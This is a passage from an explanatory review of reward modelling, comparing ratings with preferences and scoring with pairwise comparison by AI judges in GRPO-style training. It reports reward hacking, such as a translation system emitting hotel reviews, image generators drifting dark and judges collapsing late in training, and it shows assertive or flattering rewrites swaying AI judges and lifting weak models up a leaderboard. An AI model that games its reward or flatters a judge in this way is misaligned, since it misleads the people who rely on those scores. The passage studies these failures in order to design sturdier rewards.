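Shah and colleagues recommend trying both ratings and preferences on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise in each. Translations and chatbot answers have no known true quality, so a developer would have to use careful expert judgments instead.

### Judges with unpredictable scales

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that ratings can contain useful information beyond their order, even when judges use the scale in ways that standardising can't repair. Many researchers believe that only the order is worth keeping in such cases. The proof assumes only that each judge gives better items higher scores.

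Ana and Ben from the earlier example show how the proof works. Ana would give translation A 0.9 and translation B 0.8, and Ben, who is harsher, would give them 0.7 and 0.6. Each rates only one translation, chosen at random, so there is no ranking to use. Picking the translation with the higher score is right if Ana rates A, and wrong if Ben does, which is no better than tossing a coin. Wang and Shah instead pick the higher-scored translation with probability

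$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two scores. If Ana rates A and Ben rates B, the gap is 0.3 and the rule is right 61.5% of the time. If they swap, the gap is 0.1 in the wrong direction, and the rule is right 45.5% of the time. The average is 53.5%. The rule always beats a coin toss because the assignment that favours the better item always produces the larger lead for it.

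A 3.5-point advantage is too small to justify building a reward model on it, but the result shows that badly calibrated ratings still contain more information than a ranking. Wang and Shah apply it to careful work such as reviewing papers and exclude quick crowd tasks, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings. They also quote the programme chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who found that normalising reviewers' scores did significant harm. Standardising is therefore not always a safe way to correct for calibration when each judge rates only a few items.

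### Which conditions favour which loss

The choice depends mainly on whether the developer needs to know how good each answer is. If so, the model must be trained on ratings. If the algorithm only compares answers to the same prompt, as REINFORCE did in the HelpSteer2 study, a preference loss is a reasonable choice. Ratings worked better in the 2018 translation experiment and preferences worked better for ReMedy partly because the tests differed in whether they required absolute scores.

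Subtracting one answer's rating from another's removes a judge's harshness only if the same judge rated all the answers to a prompt. Otherwise each difference contains two judges' errors, and the developer should standardise the ratings first or use regression on ratings averaged over several judges.

Training on differences is also more attractive when the reward model is small or each prompt has many scored answers. With a large model and two answers per prompt, the evidence favours neither loss. It does support using the strength of a preference, and the scaled loss worked better for this than a margin.

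Collecting ratings and preferences together costs less than running two separate campaigns, because annotators who have just rated two answers have already read them. In the HelpSteer2 experiment, adding preferences raised the reward model's benchmark score by 0.7 points over ratings alone. It is not known whether this also produces a better language model. The data is public, so researchers could test this by training one language model on each reward (ratings, preferences, and both) with the same algorithm, then having people both rate and compare the results.

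## Should an AI judge score answers one at a time or compare them during training?

Many developers now use an AI judge to supply the reward. The model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, and the judge either scores each one alone or compares them in pairs. A bias in the judge does more harm in training than in evaluation, because training reinforces the answers the bias favors.

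### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant style changes sway AI judges more when they compare answers than when they score them. Each judge compared pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench in both orders and also scored each answer alone from 1 to 7. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote whichever answer the judge had liked less, making it more assertive, more wordy and learned, or more flattering. Its instructions were to keep every fact, number and mistake. The researchers counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

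| Judge | Flips with scores | Flips with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Each of the three styles flipped about 35% of comparisons and 9% to 10% of the preferences implied by scores. The large judges were no harder to sway than the small ones.

MT-Bench has no objectively right answers, so the researchers also used 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program can check. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all three rules, then rewrote it in each style without breaking any. The judges were told to consider only the formatting, so the correct verdict was a tie. When judges scored answers one at a time, they gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie for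 only 2% to 7% of pairs, although the prompt offered that option.

In a harder version of the test, two large judges had to tell an answer that followed every rule from one that broke some. Scoring and comparison both worked well until the researchers made the worse answer more assertive. Comparisons then became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, while scores stayed about as accurate as before.

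A developer could exploit this weakness to climb a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six language models in MT-Bench using Elo, a chess rating system that follows the same logic as the Bradley-Terry model. They then rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models to be more assertive. These models rose considerably in the ranking based on comparisons and moved less in the one based on scores. But the score-based ranking wasn't clearly more accurate, because even before the rewriting it had put GPT-4, the most capable of the six, among the bottom three.

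### Do ties explain the low flip rate?

The flip rate is 9% partly because ties don't count as flips. The rewritten answer has to score higher than its rival. Suppose two answers score 5 and 6, and rewriting the first in a more assertive tone raises its score to 6. The judge has given a full point for tone, but the answers are now tied, so there is no flip. A language model trained on these scores would still learn from that extra point, so the flip rate understates how much style affects scores.

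Ties can't be the whole explanation, though. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would also give equally good answers the same score, but it could not have detected the answers that broke formatting rules.

The 35% flip rate may be too high for a different reason. The experiment had no neutral rewrite to show how often any change flips a verdict. Verdicts on close comparisons can vary even when the answers stay the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge the same pairs of answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which the same models scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. Yagubyan also varied their order, which probably caused some of the reversals. The 35% may also include justified flips, because several MT-Bench answers came from weak early models and o3-mini may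 have improved their wording in ways that a judge should reward.

The four judges in the main experiment were open-weight models from two families, and much stronger judges now exist. More importantly, Tripathi and colleagues edited finished answers and did not train a language model against either kind of judge. A model in training could learn to inflate single scores in ways nobody tested. For example, the translation system that learned to output hotel reviews for unrelated sentences was exploiting a metric that scores one output at a time.

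### When comparing works better

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) also found in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing answers makes AI judges easier to mislead, but only when an answer is designed to mislead them. In each of their 319 deceptive pairs, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer in these pairs and in 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench's chat section.

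| Judge | Deceptive pairs, scores | Deceptive pairs, comparisons | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

On deceptive pairs, GPT-3.5 did 16 percentage points worse when comparing answers than when scoring them one at a time, but GPT-4o did only two points worse. Today's judges may therefore be less vulnerable than the ones Tripathi and colleagues tested. On ordinary pairs, every judge did better when comparing. Ties can't explain this, because each score here was an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the judge gave each one, and such averages almost never tie.

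In 64 of 100 wrong comparisons, the judge's written explanation correctly described the flaw in the deceptive answer it then chose. In another case, GPT-3.5 judged two answers to a prompt for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. When it saw both answers together, it chose a long list of applications over a description of one robot vacuum cleaner because the list was more comprehensive. Its analysis noted that the prompt called for a single example only when it analysed each answer separately before comparing them.

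Jeong and colleagues turned this into a method called PREPAIR, in which the judge writes an analysis of each answer alone and then uses both analyses to compare the answers. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on deceptive pairs rose from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as its accuracy with scoring. On MT-Bench, PREPAIR was still more accurate than scoring for all four judges, although GPT-4o-mini was about three points less accurate with PREPAIR than with plain comparison.

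Comparing also helps when scores are too coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values. Its scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs of answers, while its direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. Choosing by score achieved 21% of the possible improvement over picking at random, and choosing by comparison achieved 61%, where 100% means always picking the answer with the higher reference score. The sample included 500 very easy pairs, which raised both figures.

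Many of the tied answers differed in quality. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it compared the answers in those pairs, it picked the better one about 78% of the time. Frequent ties are therefore not necessarily a sign of appropriate caution, although the formatting experiment might suggest that they are.

Comparing answers was not always better than scoring them. When Landesberg had judges choose the best of four answers and took into account the tokens they used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. A better judge may also matter more than a different protocol. Using scores alone to choose among four answers, GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible improvement on a sample of 500 prompts, while GPT-5 achieved 21% on the full set of 5,000.

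Other researchers favour comparisons more generally. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024) reports that existing ways of calibrating an AI judge's scores don't bring them close enough to human judgments, even with human-labelled examples, and proposes ranking answers by comparison instead. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes comparisons as generally more stable than scores and closer to human judgment. Some of this advantage may come from the tests, since MT-Bench and RewardBench use human preferences between two answers as the standard, and Bansal and colleagues found that reward models did best when evaluated with the same protocol as their training data. Landesberg's reference scores were given to each answer separately, so this objection doesn't apply to his result.

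### Verdicts that depend on the order

An AI judge's comparison can also depend on which answer comes first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs of summaries each, in both orders and without a tie option. Swapping the order reversed the verdict for 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120b and for 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1.

A judge that merely finds the answers hard to tell apart can't reverse itself this often. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows why. Suppose a judge prefers one answer and picks it with probability $p$ each time, whatever the order. The two verdicts then differ with probability

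$$2p(1-p)\le 0.5$$

Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability $q$. The verdicts contradict each other whenever it picks the same position twice, which has probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

In that study, a judge from Google's Gemma family reversed 78.8% of its verdicts. The first explanation can't account for a rate that high, but a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time would reverse about that many. A language model trained on this judge's verdicts, with each pair of answers shown in only one order, would mostly learn noise.

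Stronger judges tend to be less biased by the order of the answers. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 judges, the first answer's share of wins was 0.2 percentage points away from 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points away for Qwen 3 8B. But a judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others can look unbiased on average. Long answers also remain difficult to judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

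The usual remedy is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) did this when testing how well AI judges compare search results for relevance. Between 24% and 45% of pairs became ties, but the remaining verdicts were right at least 85% of the time. Asking twice doubles the number of calls to the judge and brings back some of the ties that comparing was supposed to avoid. It would not have prevented the flips that Tripathi and colleagues found, because their judges already saw every pair in both orders.

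Comparisons can also form cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, as they did in WMT's rankings. Tripathi and colleagues found such contradictions in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B and 7.6% with Llama 3 70B. Scores can't form cycles, because numbers always have an order.

In another test, the judges ranked three answers, then ranked them again after the researchers replaced one. The other two switched order in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced answer came last in the list, and in 14% to 17% when it came first. In training, an answer's reward would therefore depend partly on which answers it was compared with.

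### What GRPO does with close scores

The training algorithm also affects which protocol works better. Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and standardises their rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

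Standardising removes differences in offset and slope between prompts, but it also removes the size of the gaps between answers' scores. In the first two rows below, the judge scores four answers to one prompt. In the last two, an error raises the first answer's score by 0.04.

| Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 | 0.815 | 0.011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
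| 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.84, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 | 0.825 | 0.011 | 1.34, −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 |
| 0.24, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.510 | 0.210 | −1.28, −0.52, 0.43, 1.38 |

The first two groups have identical advantages, although the answers in the first are almost equally good and those in the second differ widely in quality. The same scoring error hardly matters in the second group, but in the first it gives the worst answer the highest score, and training then reinforces that answer as strongly as it would a real improvement.

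An exact tie is much safer than a near-tie. If all the answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the language model learns nothing from that prompt. But if a judge gave a plain answer 5.98 and an assertive one 6.01, GRPO would turn that gap into advantages of −1 and +1 in a group of two. The high tie rates that Tripathi and colleagues reported may not carry over to training, because their judges' scores were probability-weighted averages, which the researchers presumably rounded before counting ties.

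### Win rates as rewards

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, proposed replacing scores with comparisons to fix this problem. They worked with images instead of text, but the training algorithm is the same. A judge compares the images in each group, and each image's reward is its win rate:

$$w_i=\frac{\text{number of images that image } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}$$

GRPO then standardises the win rates as it would standardise scores.

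The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, with several rewards. When they used scores from the UnifiedReward model, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. When they used another scoring model, HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated, and image quality collapsed after about 160 training steps. Images from the generator trained with Pref-GRPO showed neither problem.

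The next table gives results on UniGenBench, the researchers' own test of how well images match their prompts, and on ImageReward, a quality score they did not use in training.

| Reward in training | UniGenBench | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.3 | 1.27 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.3 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 1.44 |

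The third row is the most informative because it uses the same scores as the second. According to Wang and colleagues, converting those scores to win rates already greatly reduced the darkening, so the form of the reward seems to affect reward hacking. But the conversion raised the UniGenBench score by only 0.7 points, compared with 5.1 for switching to direct comparisons. Those comparisons came from a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, so a better judge could explain part of the larger gain. To test this, researchers would need to use the same model to score images and to compare them.

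Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider spread of win rates, but this explanation is incomplete because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the wider spread. For example, four images ranked without ties have win rates of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. GRPO standardises these to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same advantages as for the four close scores above.

Win rates limit the influence of outliers. If one image in a group of eight scores above seven others that are tied, its advantage is 2.65, however small its lead. With win rates from a ranking without ties, the best image gets at most 1.53. This may be why the conversion helped, since an image that exploits a flaw in the scoring model often gets an unusually high score.

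Win rates can still magnify noise. If all the images are equally good and the judge guesses, some will win more often by chance, and GRPO will reward them. In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a generator of driving videos and reduce this risk by counting a comparison as a win only if the judge is more than 85% confident. Wang and colleagues found that moderate noise did limited damage. When they reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the UniGenBench score fell from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above the result of training on UnifiedReward's scores.

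### The cost of comparing

Scoring takes one call to the judge per answer, while comparing takes one call per pair:

| Answers per prompt | Scoring | Comparing each pair once | Comparing each pair in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |

Each comparison also requires the judge to read two answers instead of one. The delay can grow more slowly than the number of calls, because the judge can handle many calls at once. In the image experiment, switching from scores to comparisons increased the time for computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16. But the reported number of calls implies that the judge saw each pair only once, and checking both orders would have doubled that number.

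Developers can also make fewer comparisons, and Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to do so in *IRPM*. For $n$ answers, a knockout tournament needs roughly $n\log n$ comparisons, and comparing every answer with one reference answer needs about $n$. The researchers note that no one has measured how much accuracy these shortcuts lose. For example, if the reference answer is unusually good or bad, almost every comparison will have the same result and the language model will learn little.

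### Training a single-answer judge on preferences

Like a Bradley-Terry reward model, a judge trained with IRPM learns from preferences and scores one answer at a time, but it writes a critique before each score.

For each pair in the training data, the judge evaluates the preferred and the rejected answer separately, several times each. Its scores vary because its critiques do. IRPM rewards critiques that lead to scores in the right order. In the simplest version, each score is compared with all of the other answer's scores, and the reward is the fraction of these comparisons in which the preferred answer scores higher.

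Suppose the judge gives the preferred answer 8 and 6, and the rejected answer 5 and 7. The rewards are:

| Evaluation | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, first | 8 | 1 (beats 5 and 7) |
| Preferred answer, second | 6 | 0.5 (beats only 5) |
| Rejected answer, first | 5 | 1 (below 8 and 6) |
| Rejected answer, second | 7 | 0.5 (below only 8) |

GRPO then makes the critiques that led to the scores 8 and 5 more probable. The judge never needs a human rating, and after training it can score any number of answers with one call per answer.

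Song and colleagues trained their judges on about 21,000 human preferences from HelpSteer3-Preference, leaving out the weakest ones. On three benchmarks, the judges did 2.8% better on average than earlier single-answer judges that write critiques, and came close to the best judges that compare answers. They also used IRPM to train language models, and report better results than with comparing judges, with much less computation. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether to score or compare during training, though the judges also differed in other ways.

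*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method, with a judge that also writes some of its own scoring criteria. The paper compares this judge with a Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same language model, Qwen3-14B, and trained on the same preferences. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small errors and avoids being swayed by attractive style. For the last column, each reward model picked the best of eight answers by a small model, and an AI judge compared its choices with GPT-4.1-nano's answers.

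| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Win rate of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 89.9 | 70.9 | 15.7% |
| PaTaRM | 87.2 | 80.3 | 20.3% |

Picking at random gave a win rate of 14.2%. The Bradley-Terry model did better on RewardBench but barely improved the choice of answers, so here too a benchmark score did not predict usefulness. PaTaRM's lead was smaller when a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the answers (61.2% against 60.3%).

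Jian and colleagues also used PaTaRM to train language models. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, training with PaTaRM raised an untuned 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40.1 to 49.2. Training the same model with Skywork, an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, raised it to 46.7. Skywork and PaTaRM were built on different language models and trained on different data, so the 2.5-point gap doesn't show that PaTaRM's method is better.

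PaTaRM also shows how much accuracy a judge may lose by scoring answers one at a time. When Jian and colleagues had it compare two answers directly, without further training, its RewardBench score rose from 87.2 to 89.7, and the smaller version's rose from 84.3 to 87.0. Comparing was more accurate by less than three points, even though both judges had been trained only to score.

### How large a gap to reward

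Judges that score one answer at a time can learn to exploit the reward when trained on preferences. Jian and colleagues first gave the full reward whenever an answer's score was on the correct side of the other answer's average score, however small the gap. The smaller judge's performance collapsed late in training, which they attribute to reward hacking. The problem disappeared when they gave a slightly larger reward for gaps of more than two points.

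*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem in a judge for images. The researchers first used a reward based on the Bradley-Terry formula, which always increases as the gap between two images' scores widens. The judge's scores moved towards the two ends of the scale, so they no longer distinguished a good image from an excellent one. The researchers then switched to giving a fixed reward whenever the gap exceeded a set margin.

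Both solutions reward a tiny lead less than a clear one and stop increasing the reward once the gap is large enough. The simplest version of IRPM does only the second. Its reward stops growing once every score for the preferred answer is higher than every score for the rejected one, even if the gap is tiny.

### Scoring with rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that the judge checks before giving a score. It makes an absolute rating more structured, much as MQM does. A criterion such as "gives exactly one example" would have caught the long list of AI applications that GPT-3.5 preferred. A rubric also directs the judge's attention to the task rather than the tone, although nobody has repeated the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues with rubrics.

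PaTaRM combines a fixed rubric for each type of task with one to three criteria that the judge writes for each case. On RewardBench, the fixed rubric alone scored 80.4, the judge's own criteria alone 81.2, and both together 81.4. The judge's own criteria helped most on difficult chat questions, where they scored 70.4 alone, compared with 64.7 for the fixed rubric. The overall differences are small, so most of PaTaRM's improvement probably comes from its training.

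Bai and colleagues' judge writes specific criteria for each image, answers yes or no to each, summarises the results and gives a score. Both this judge and PaTaRM write their criteria after seeing the output, so they may hold two answers to the same prompt to different standards. Writing the rubric once per prompt would make the scores easier to compare, but the judge could then miss unexpected faults. Language models can also exploit gaps in a rubric, as Liu and colleagues noted.

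GRPO can distort rubric scores too. Suppose a rubric has five yes-or-no criteria and an answer's score is the share it meets. If seven of eight answers meet all five and score 1, while the eighth misses one and scores 0.8, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65. The eighth would get the same advantage if it missed all five and scored 0, so GRPO would penalize the language model equally for a small lapse and a complete failure. The version of REINFORCE in the HelpSteer2 experiment avoids this by subtracting the average reward of the other answers without dividing by the standard deviation. The eighth answer would then get −0.2 for missing one criterion and −1 for missing all five.
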